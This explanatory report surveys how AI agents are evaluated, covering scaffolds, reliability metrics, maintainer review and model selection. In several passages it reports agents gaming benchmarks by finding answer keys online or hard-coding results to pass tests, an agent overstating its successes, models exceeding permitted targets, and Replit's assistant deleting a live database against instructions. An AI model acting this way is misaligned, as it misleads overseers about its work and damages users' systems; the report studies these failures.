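| Claude Opus 5 | 55.7% | 59.1% (Claude Code) |
| Kimi K3 | 31.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.9% | 33.3% (Codex) |

In the common scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored far below Kimi K3. In OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, its score nearly tripled and slightly exceeded Kimi's 31.3%, although Kimi was never tested in a scaffold made for it. Switching to Codex raised GPT-5.5's score on the invoice task from at most 11% to 81%, but lowered its score on airline customer service from 38% to 23%.

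Srivastava and colleagues offer several explanations. Claude Code and Codex did not apply the common scaffold's limits on time and turns, and builds in the developers' scaffolds could use two to three times as many tokens. Developers also train their models on the tools in their own scaffolds. Finally, the common scaffold split each job between a planner and a coder that saw only the planner's written instructions, and this handoff lost the exact names of the data fields in about 10% of builds. Stronger models coped with this better, so a flaw in the scaffold looked like a lack of ability in the weaker models.

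Opus 5's lowest overall score under any condition in the study, 44.7%, was higher than GPT-5.5's highest. Models can therefore still be compared across scaffolds. A lead that holds in several scaffolds is probably due to the model, but a lead of a few points in one scaffold may disappear in another.

### What the agents did on the way

Most agent benchmarks grade the final state, such as whether the tests pass, the answer matches or the booking exists. To study what happened before that point, Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool in which a language model reads the logs of agents' runs and flags particular kinds of behaviour. They analysed 1,634 logs from three benchmarks in detail. They also checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand, which shows how often the tool flagged behaviour wrongly but not how many cases it missed.

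An outcome grader counts some tasks as solved even though the agent took a shortcut. In eight cases on AssistantBench, which asks for information scattered across the web, the agent found the benchmark's own answers online, in the published dataset or in a research paper. Other agents did well by guessing from common patterns instead of searching. On two scientific benchmarks, agents several times wrote a plausible result directly into the program so that it would pass the tests. Such a program would give the same result whatever data a user fed it.

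Some failures weren't the model's fault either. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. AssistantBench's instructions were to leave the answer blank if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to write an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then explained why they were abstaining, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer. On an airline benchmark, the researchers found test questions among the scaffold's worked examples, so they had to leave that scaffold out of the results after paying for the runs.

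In the logs, agents that explicitly checked their work, for instance by writing a test or comparing sources, were also between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may have caused some of that difference, but an agent also has more opportunity to check when a task is already going well. In AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, over 60% of failed attempts ended in an answer that broke an explicit instruction.

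Errors that do very different amounts of harm can get the same score. An agent that gives up on a flight booking gets zero, and so does one that leaks the customer's card details while trying. In the logs, agents sometimes paid for flights with the wrong credit card. Suppose two agents each complete 80 of 100 bookings, which would tie them on a leaderboard. The first hands its 20 failures back to a clerk, who spends $5 of working time on each, for a total of $100. The second hands back 15, also at $5 each, and charges the wrong card for the other five, which cost $200 each to put right, for a total of $1,075.

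A grader could subtract points for harmful errors, but somebody would have to decide how many abandoned bookings are as bad as one wrong charge, and an airline and a charity might reasonably give different answers. Leaderboards would be more useful if they listed the kinds of failure alongside the score, though a person or a program would have to read the logs to identify them.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

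Software is the easiest kind of long work to grade automatically, because a program can run the tests, but the people who maintain the code often disagree with the test results. In August 2025, METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, reported on an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to add to the project as it stood. It lacked its own tests or documentation, or it didn't meet the project's style and quality standards. METR estimated that a person would need a little under half an hour, on average, to bring a passing attempt up to standard.

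That was a small study of one model. In March 2026, METR published a larger one based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and decided whether they would accept them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore measured the agents against 68% rather than 100%, so an agent with a raw acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%.

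After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their automated test score. Roughly half the changes that passed the tests would have been rejected. Some did not properly fix the bug, some broke other code, and others worked but were badly written.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have closed part of the gap, so METR did not present it as a fixed limit on what the models could do. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and today's may do much better. Benchmark designers have responded with tests such as FrontierCode 2.0, which is meant to measure whether maintainers would accept a change.

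Tests that an agent writes for itself are an even poorer guide. In AppSci-Bench, models could write their own tests and revise their work until the score stopped rising. In 65% of builds, they reached a nearly perfect score on these tests, after two or three rounds on average. Across 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, the work improved by an average of 16.9 points on the model's own tests but only 3.2 points on unseen data. The tests usually showed correctly whether the work had improved, but they greatly overstated the gain. When a long job ends with "all tests pass", it is therefore worth finding out who wrote the tests.

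### Does the work get done faster?

One could measure whether AI helps people finish their work sooner, rather than grade its output. METR tried this in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Reviews of new models that rely on users' impressions may be wrong in the same way.

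A follow-up that METR described in February 2026 suggested that AI saved developers time instead. Developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less. Both intervals include zero, running from 38% less to 9% more time for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted its help. The experiment therefore lost the people and the work that probably benefited most, so the true gain was likely larger. METR decided to redesign the study. Both experiments also predate the current models, and neither provides much evidence about beginners or people working on unfamiliar code.

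Measuring time avoids some of the problems with graders, because time spent repairing an agent's work counts against the agent. But people choose different work when they have an agent. A developer may add a feature they would never have attempted alone, and comparing hours per task does not account for that added work.

### Why good work is hard to define

A program can check a task with one right answer, such as multiplication, but a rough brief for a slide presentation has thousands of acceptable results, and two good managers might disagree about which is best. In AppSci-Bench, a program determines the whole score for airline customer service, where the booking either follows the rules or doesn't. It determines 25% of the score for turning recorded calls into structured notes, 21% for slides, and none for answering managers' questions about customer data. Language models judge the rest,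 with the usual weaknesses of model graders.

A longer checklist only partly solves this. A test that requires a section on risks may penalise an agent that covers them throughout its report, but without that requirement, an agent that ignores the risks may pass. A checklist can also give full marks to work that makes no sense as a whole.

The finished product is only part of what the user receives. Suppose two agents each produce a correct budget for a school. One leaves its formulas in the cells and lists its three assumptions, while the other types in the totals without explanation. A grader that compares the totals will score them equally, but the bursar can check the first in ten minutes and will need most of an afternoon to rebuild the second. If the second agent also overwrote last year's file, the bursar may not find out until the auditors ask for it.

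For this reason, "the best agent" has no meaning until someone specifies what counts as finished, which side effects are unacceptable and who will check the work. People disagree about these things for human employees too, and organisations manage by giving feedback and learning over months which tasks each person can do unsupervised. A benchmark needs criteria that are fixed in advance and the same for everyone. A small company can do better for its own purposes by giving five jobs it has already finished to each agent, in the scaffold it plans to use, and timing how long its staff take to make the results usable.

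## Reliability: succeeding once and succeeding every time

Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. An agent that cancels the right flight on Monday may cancel the wrong one on Tuesday, after exactly the same request. A company that tests an agent once on each of five past jobs therefore learns whether the agent can do them, but not whether it would do them again next week.

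### At least once, or every time

Suppose a tester gives an agent the same task *k* times. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is called pass@k, and the chance that all of them succeed is pass^k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

For a whole benchmark, the tester works out the figure for each task and takes the average. Three agents with the same average success can then look very different over eight attempts:

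| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Certain on half the tasks, 80% chance on the rest | 90% | Almost 100% | 58% |
| Certain on nine tasks in ten, hopeless on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An agent with an average success rate of 90% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%. It is 43% if the agent is equally likely to fail on every task, and 90% if all its failures fall on tasks it never gets right.

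Only repeated runs can show which kind of agent one has. If four out of five runs of a task succeed, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but that shortcut slightly overestimates pass^2 on average.

A high pass@k is enough for a programmer whose tests can pick out the one good attempt. An airline needs a high pass^k, because eight customers with the same request should all get the correct answer. Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers.

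### Errors over many steps

The same arithmetic applies to the steps within one job. If any error ruins the result and each step has a 1% chance of error, a 20-step job succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step job only 37%. To succeed at the 100-step job 90% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

That calculation assumes that the agent never notices a mistake. If the chance of an error at each step is *e* and the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, then the chance of finishing *n* steps correctly is

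(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

With *e* = 1% and *r* = 80%, the 100-step job succeeds 82% of the time instead of 37%. Repairing four out of five mistakes therefore has the same effect as making one-fifth as many. But an agent that keeps revising its work can also spoil steps that were right. If it spoils 0.5% of the correct steps, the success rate falls back to 50%. Some errors also can't be repaired, such as a mistake in an email that has already been sent, so a check is most useful just before an irreversible step.

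Real errors are seldom independent. A date the agent misreads at step 3 may make every later step wrong. Agents that run the same model also share weaknesses. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which such agents tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate success rates gave the wrong answer. This matters most when one agent checks another. Suppose an agent gets 10% of invoices wrong and a second agent checks its work. If the second agent's mistakes are independent of the first's and it misses 10% of errors, 1% of invoices go out wrong. If it is a copy of the first and misses half of the errors, 5% of invoices go out wrong.

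### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Some of the researchers behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard have tried to measure reliability directly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries judge their systems, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

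Consistency starts from repeated runs of each task. If *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed, then

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)².

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The researchers average this score with two others. One compares which actions the agent took on each run and in what order. The other falls as the runs vary more in cost and time. If the standard deviation of each is half its average, for example, this score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

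Robustness is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests scores 0.75. The study also tested agents when tools failed and when data arrived in a different format.

For predictability, the agent states after each task how confident it is of having succeeded. If *c* is that confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

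predictability = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)².

A task at 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.01 if the agent was right and 0.81 if it was wrong. The score combines two abilities, and an agent can have one without the other. Calibration means that tasks with a stated confidence of 80% succeed about 80% of the time, and discrimination means that successes get higher confidence than failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its user knows how many results are wrong but can't tell which ones.

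The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has its own score:

safety = 1 − (chance of breaking a rule) × (average severity of the violations).

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). They used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 tasks from the airline part of τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. Every agent attempted each task five times.

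### What improved in 24 months

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The parts of reliability moved very differently:

| Measure | Change in newer models |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Still low, with no dependable gain across both benchmarks |
| Robustness to faults and new formats | Near the maximum for most models |
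| Robustness to rewording | Modest gains, large differences between models |
| Calibration | Clearly better, especially in Claude models |
| Discrimination | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Compliance with rules | Clearly better |

Smaller models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so, although they did worse on calibration, robustness and safety. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and therefore varies more between runs. The formula may also explain at least part of the result. A small model that fails a hard task five times out of five scores a perfect 1 for consistency, while a large model that solves it three times out of five scores 0.04. Anyone who needs the task done would still prefer the large model. The measure is still useful, because a company can plan around a task that always fails, but a consistency score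 means little without the accuracy score.

The high scores for handling faults also deserve some caution. The test made 20% of tool calls fail at first. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test software then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. Only about a tenth of the faults would remain after three retries, so roughly 2% of all calls would have failed for good. Agents that coped with this may still do badly when an airline's booking system is down for an hour. The researchers say their disturbances cover only some of what agents meet in practice.

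Rewording the requests with realistic typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments was a harder test. Several models lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA, but most leading models lost little on τ-bench. This is probably because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slightly different reading of a request leads to the same one, whereas on the open web it can lead to an entirely different search.

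In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) measured a similar weakness by changing the standing instructions on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Models with similar averages differed in how much their scores moved, with standard deviations from 0.63 to 2.63 points. They advise choosing a stable model first and only then looking at the average, which is sensible when the averages are close, but not as a general rule. A model that averages 85 with a standard deviation of 2.63 will still score about 80 under an unusually bad set of instructions, which is as good as a perfectly steady model that averages 80.

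Calibration improved from a poor start, but on τ-bench all the agents were still badly overconfident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that meaningfully helped separate good work from bad. Part of the apparent overconfidence in earlier results came from errors in the benchmark's answer key, which made rightly confident agents look overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, predictability improved more than any other score.

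Compliance seems to have kept improving in later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers get, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own products, and the test covers only one kind of overreach.

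Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and they used a single scaffold for each, although another might have produced a different profile. GPT-4o judged the safety violations, and it is much older than the best models it was judging. Other researchers could reasonably choose different measures or weights. The study also turned off random word choice wherever a model allowed it, so users who need some randomness to get the best accuracy may see less consistency than the study found. Beyond these limitations, the study includes only 26 airline tasks and no model released after May 2026. It is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds, but it can't show how reliable GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 is.

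### Why safety stays out of the average

An average lets a gain in one place make up for a loss in another, even when customers wouldn't accept the trade. Suppose safety were a fourth equal part of the reliability score, and an agent wiped a customer's database in one job out of a hundred. If that failure had the maximum severity of 1, the agent's safety score would be 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. This would lower its overall score by only 0.0025, which it could offset by raising its consistency score by 0.01.

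Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint. An agent's reliability score counts only if the agent stays within the limits on harm. As an example of what these limits are meant to prevent, they cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a company's live database in 2025 although its instructions forbade this.

However, the safety score itself still averages minor and severe violations together. Minor violations have a severity of 0.25, so an agent that commits one in 4% of jobs scores 0.99, the same as the agent that wipes databases in 1% of them. A buyer needs to see the number of severe violations separately.

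Rare disasters are also hard to find by testing. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. If an agent does something catastrophic in 1% of runs, there is a 27% chance that it never does so in 130 independent runs. If the rate is 0.1%, that chance is 88%. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and no one can show that an agent is anywhere near that reliable by running a benchmark. For the worst outcomes, it is much safer to withhold the permissions that make them possible, such as the ability to delete the database.

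### Easy questions, asked again and again

Agents can fail in many ways that have little to do with the model. To isolate the model, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) used single questions that most people find easy in *Humanity's First Exam*. They started from embarrassing model mistakes that users had posted on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. The final set has 544 questions in families of four close variants, so a model has to succeed on repeated tries and on slightly different versions of the same problem.

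The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to answer a family of questions consistently, they averaged 85.8%, so they made at least one mistake in about one family in seven. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon, according to Rojas's *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026).

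All five models reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but couldn't do so every time. Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text, probably because it doesn't help a model that has misread the picture.

The 85.8% comes from questions chosen to expose weak spots, so it doesn't estimate how leading models handle easy questions in general. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five slightly older models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they preferred questions where a failure would look absurd. An office that uses a model to add up typed expenses will probably see fewer errors, and one that has it read photographs of receipts may see more.

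The exam also seems to contradict the finding that small models are as consistent as large ones, but the two use different measures. Among the 12 leading and faster models that Kelly and colleagues chart, consistent success ranged from 92.4% to 18.6%. A model that fails every time gets no credit on their measure but full credit for outcome consistency. The exam's measure is more useful for a user who needs correct answers.

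### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

A perfect model would be consistent and could safely report 100% confidence every time. One might therefore argue that reliability is the same thing as capability, and that developers who raise accuracy will get reliability without working on it separately.

A separate measure of consistency adds little once a model is very accurate on the work a user gives it. At an average success rate of 90%, pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, can be anywhere from 43% to 90%. At 99%, it must be between 92% and 99%, and at 99.9% it cannot fall below 99.2%.

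Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds at perfect accuracy, but reply that today's agents are far from it on realistic work and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Recent evidence supports the reply. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its capability index, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

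High accuracy also doesn't guarantee reliability. A model that scores 99% on a benchmark may do worse when requests are worded the way customers write, and the 1% it gets wrong may include payments to the wrong account.

Reliability is better understood as the spread around capability, cost-efficiency and behavioural fit than as a fourth quality, because each of the three can vary from one run to the next. A model can be very capable, which pass@k roughly measures, and still have a low pass^k. The cost of the same request also varies, so spending can exceed a budget even if the average is low. An agent that nearly always asks before it spends money has good behavioural fit on average, but a single exception can still matter a lot to its user.

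How much a model's answers can acceptably vary depends on the task. A novelist who asks for a plot twist ten times would want different ones.

### The same agent with and without a reviewer

Suppose an airline gets 100 refund requests a day. A clerk needs six minutes to answer one, or ten hours for all of them. An agent drafts the replies and gets 90 right. If the clerk spends a minute checking each draft and rewrites the ten bad ones, the work takes two hours and 40 minutes, which makes the agent an excellent assistant. If the airline lets the same agent send its replies directly, it saves the clerk's remaining time, but ten customers a day get a wrong answer.

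A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages for one wrong answer from its chatbot. The chatbot had told a customer that he could travel to a family funeral and claim a discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this. If the chatbot had only drafted the reply, a clerk who knew the policy would probably have caught the mistake.

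Instead of reviewing every reply or none, the clerk could check only the 20 in which the agent has least confidence. If the agent discriminates well between its correct and incorrect replies, those 20 might contain eight of the ten errors, and two would reach customers. If its confidence is unrelated to whether a reply is correct, the 20 will contain two errors on average, and eight will reach customers. The agent's accuracy is 90% in both cases, so whether partial review works depends on its predictability.

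The pattern of failures matters just as much. If all ten bad replies concern group bookings, the airline can send group bookings to the clerk and leave the rest to the agent. It can't do that with an agent that has a 10% chance of failing on every request, but one run per task would give both agents the same score.

Review becomes less reliable when errors are rare, because people check less carefully when they seldom find anything. Suppose the clerk catches nine of the ten errors each day, so one reaches customers. The airline then buys a better agent that makes only two errors a day, but the clerk grows less careful and catches only 40% of its errors. An average of 1.2 errors a day now reach customers, even though the new agent makes a fifth as many. A manager can guard against this by adding a few drafts with known errors and counting how many the clerk finds.

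An airline needs evidence before it drops the review. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and test results for the exact system in question. In their scheme, an agent that passes a doubtful case to a person has done its job correctly. If failures are independent, it takes 299 correct replies in a row to be 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of requests. At 100 requests a day, the clerk's ordinary checking would supply that evidence in three days. The count has to start again after any change to the model, the prompt or the booking system.

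## Choosing a model when the dimensions disagree

An airline that tests three agents on its refund requests may find that the most accurate one is also the most expensive and the most likely to take actions nobody asked for. Which one it should buy depends on how much it values correct refunds relative to saving money and avoiding unwanted actions, so more testing will not settle the choice. Another company with the same results could reasonably choose a different agent.

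### What a model is worth to one user

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) treats a leaderboard and a practitioner who uses models in their work as two consumers of models, and compares their utility functions. The leaderboard's utility depends only on a model's rank. The practitioner's also depends on the memory, electricity and waiting time the model needs, because those burdens fall only on the practitioner. A model can therefore rank first and still be worthless to someone who lacks the resources to run it.

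Any gain in accuracy helps a practitioner a little, but it changes a model's leaderboard rank only if the model overtakes another. If the leader scores 92%, a lightweight, cheap model that scores 85% brings its developer little attention, although many people might prefer it. Leaderboards have improved since 2020. Artificial Analysis, for example, publishes costs alongside scores. But no leaderboard can account for how much an error would matter to a particular reader.

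A user can estimate that with a simple formula. If an overstep is a run in which the model does something outside its instructions, then the average value of a run is

utility = success rate × value of a success − cost − overstep rate × damage per overstep.

Take three models, none of which dominates another:

| Model | Success rate | Cost per run | Overstep rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | $2.00 | 5% |
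| B | 85% | $0.30 | 1% |
| C, the oldest | 80% | $0.05 | 1% |

Each of them is the best choice for somebody:

| User | Value of a success | Damage per overstep | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop that wants product descriptions | $2 | $1 | −$0.21 | $1.39 | **$1.54** |
| Consultancy whose staff read every draft | $100 | $20 | **$89.00** | $84.50 | $79.75 |
| Insurer whose agent pays claims | $100 | $1,000 | $40.00 | **$74.70** | $69.95 |

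The shop would lose money with A, because each run costs as much as a success is worth and some runs fail. For the consultancy, A's extra successes are worth far more than the $2. For the insurer, A's oversteps do $50 of damage per run on average, which outweighs its lead in accuracy.

The inputs don't have to be exact. B and C overstep equally often, so B beats C whenever a success is worth more than $5, regardless of the damage an overstep does. When a success is worth $100, A beats B until the damage reaches $132.50, so the insurer only needs to know whether an overstep costs it clearly more than that.

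Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose a similar calculation that puts a price on each error, each second of waiting and each request the model declines. They recommend finding the best model at each of a range of prices, since the same model is often best across much of the range.

A price assigned to a model's errors can easily leave out some of the harm, as one estimate for a wrong medical diagnosis does. It combines an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 with an estimate that one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333 per error. This counts only what the doctor's side might pay and omits the harm to patients who never sue. A hospital that used the figure to choose a model would therefore be weighing its insurer's losses rather than the full harm to patients.

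Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people should use the most powerful model available for most meaningful work, because errors cost more than tokens. On hard maths questions, they found that models that reason before answering were better value once an error cost more than 20 cents (the paper's abstract gives one cent). An error that takes a person five minutes to fix costs 20 cents at a wage of $2.40 an hour. The advice is good for short questions that cost a few cents each, but weaker for agents, whose runs can cost tens of dollars. The experiments also didn't put a price on oversteps, which are the reason A is the wrong choice for the insurer.

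### Weights, thresholds and hard constraints

The utility formula is a weighted sum with the weights in dollars, so it lets strengths offset weaknesses, as an average does. For example, one model that writes letters to patients might score 90 for accuracy and 40 for tone, a second 40 and 90, and a third 60 and 60. No choice of weights ranks the third model first, because one of the others always has a weighted average of at least 65, compared with the third's 60. But if a letter needs at least 55 on both qualities, only the third model is fit to use.

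Splitting the letters equally between the first two models would give an average of 65 on both qualities. That might satisfy a clinic that cared only about averages, but each patient would get one letter, with the strengths and weaknesses of whichever model wrote it.

A minimum threshold protects against this kind of trade, although it treats 54.9 and 55 as completely different when no test is precise enough to distinguish them. A law against sending patients' records abroad has to be a hard constraint, as safety was in the reliability scores. The methods give different results for A, B and C:

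| Method | What the user must decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A price for every dimension | One winner, which depends on the prices |
| Pareto frontier | Which dimensions matter | All three remain |
| Thresholds, such as 82% success for at most $1 | An acceptable level for each dimension | B |
| Hard constraint, such as no more than 2% oversteps | What is unacceptable at any price | B and C remain |

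Finding the frontier requires the least input from the user but often rules out few models. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) use the methods in a sensible order. They first remove every model that breaks a hard constraint, then find the frontier among the rest. They also exclude any model that nobody has measured on a relevant quality, because filling the gap with a zero or an average would invent a result. A user can then apply prices to the few remaining models.

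### What voting theory implies for rankings

Public rankings have to combine tests without knowing any reader's prices, and this creates a problem familiar from elections. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. Some leaderboards, such as HELM, use only the order in which each test places the models, and rank a model by how often it beats the others. In an example from the paper, nine tests rank three models, here called K, L and M, and then a fourth model, N, joins:

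| Number of tests | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | K, L, M | K, L, N, M |
| 3 | L, M, K | L, N, M, K |
| 2 | M, K, L | M, K, L, N |

If a model gets one win each time it places above another on a test, K and L tie at 10 wins and M has 7. After N joins, L has 19 wins and K has 16. (The paper gives K the equivalent of 17, but the rankings add up to 16.) N breaks the tie because L beats N on all nine tests and K beats N on only six, even though the order of K and L hasn't changed on any test.

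The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no clever rule can avoid every problem of this kind. With three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall order for any possible set of rankings.
- It puts one candidate above another whenever all the voters do.
- Its order for two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two.
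- No single voter always decides the result.

Zhang and Hardt searched eleven benchmarks that use rankings for the set of weaker models that, if added, would most change the order of the top fifth. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model could move by half the length of that top fifth or more. This is a worst case, and adding ordinary models would usually change the order less. Rankings also tended to be less stable where the tests disagreed more, which is a problem because people combine tests to capture different abilities. Combining copies of one test would give a perfectly stable ranking but no more information than a single copy.

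Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to benchmarks that average scores, since adding a new model leaves the other models' averages unchanged. But tests with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the ranking. If models range from 10 to 90 on one test and from 60 to 65 on another, the first test largely decides the order even when both have the same weight. Zhang and Hardt narrowed the spread on some tests by replacing part of the answer key with random answers, which shouldn't change how models compare on those tests. The overall order still changed on all seven benchmarks that average scores.

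The theorem also doesn't show that a consistent ranking is impossible in practice. It requires a method that works for every conceivable set of rankings, and real test results are more orderly than that. They can still produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters ranking the models on exams in 57 subjects, and found a cycle of three models in 51 of them. In formal logic, for instance, most measures ranked GPT-4 above Qwen 1.5, Qwen 1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4.

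But they also identified conditions that rule out cycles. One is that the models can be placed in a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. This condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried (41%). In those cases, majority voting gives a consistent order.

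A consistent order can still be a poor guide, because votes don't reflect the size of a difference. GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 in formal logic partly because its answers were 0.17 bytes shorter on average, even though GPT-4 was 25 points more accurate. Someone who assigned a value to each quality would give the 0.17 bytes almost no weight, and the cycle would disappear.

Putting a price on each dimension helps less when several people must agree on the prices. The City of Amsterdam compared more than 30 models for government work in Dutch, on factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, report that no model was best on all six. When seven of the city's experts rated ten values, six gave inclusion the highest possible score. But 429 users of the city's internal chatbot put quality and factuality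 first by a wide margin and rated inclusion and sustainability much lower.

Samson and colleagues suggest that the users may not have been aware of the wider risks. Each group may also have given most weight to its own responsibilities. A civil servant needs a correct letter by noon, and a sustainability officer has to account for the electricity. No formula can settle whose priorities should count, so the city has to decide that openly.

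### When one number is enough

A composite score is quick to look up and usually ranks two models correctly when they are far apart. If one model beats another on every test, it ranks higher whatever weights the composite uses. This is often true of models released years apart, which partly explains why benchmarks look so highly correlated over long periods. Someone who wants to know whether a current model is more capable than one from 2023 doesn't need to compare them on six dimensions.

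A single number also helps people decide what to ignore. Dartmouth's *AI Model Benchmark Comparison* (2026) advises people to shortlist models using benchmarks that match their task, then try the finalists on their own work. Its worked example shows why the second step matters. To compare two free models on mathematics, it uses a science exam instead of the only maths exam that both developers reported, because the maths questions change every year.

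People may treat small differences in scores as large ones. Staff told Samson and colleagues in interviews that if they saw raw scores, they would be tempted to pick the highest-scoring model, even when another would do the job equally well and better suit the city's other aims. The city's public overview therefore shows factuality and honesty on a five-step scale. This hides meaningless differences, although two nearly equal models can still fall on different steps.

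### Building a private test

The finalists are usually too close for public scores to separate, so the next step is to test them on one's own tasks. Grynets and colleagues at the software company EPAM Systems describe an eight-step method. The team choosing a model defines the tasks and how to mark them, connects the application to the test software, finalizes the test plan, runs the models, checks the test itself, compares the results, chooses one, and keeps monitoring it.

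Each model runs inside a small working version of the real application, with the same tools and documents. EPAM's three applications were an agent that converts databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL, a chatbot that answers from a company's documentation, and an agent that handles office requests such as filing a support ticket.

The test itself also needed checking. At one point, an empty answer outscored the real conversion agent on every headline measure the team had published. One measure compared what the converted code printed with what the original did, and many of the originals printed nothing, so a blank answer matched them perfectly. Anyone can check for this by scoring a blank answer before scoring the models. The team also found that a network outage had caused 109 apparent failures, which it now records as inconclusive.

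An agent's own report is the weakest evidence, and a comparison with the real system is the strongest. In the latest full run, the conversion agent reported success on 114 of 216 pieces of code, but 25 of those 114 were wrong or impossible to verify. The team treats a language model's verdict as advice only when it marks the work. One such judge changed its verdict on 16% of items when it marked them a second time.

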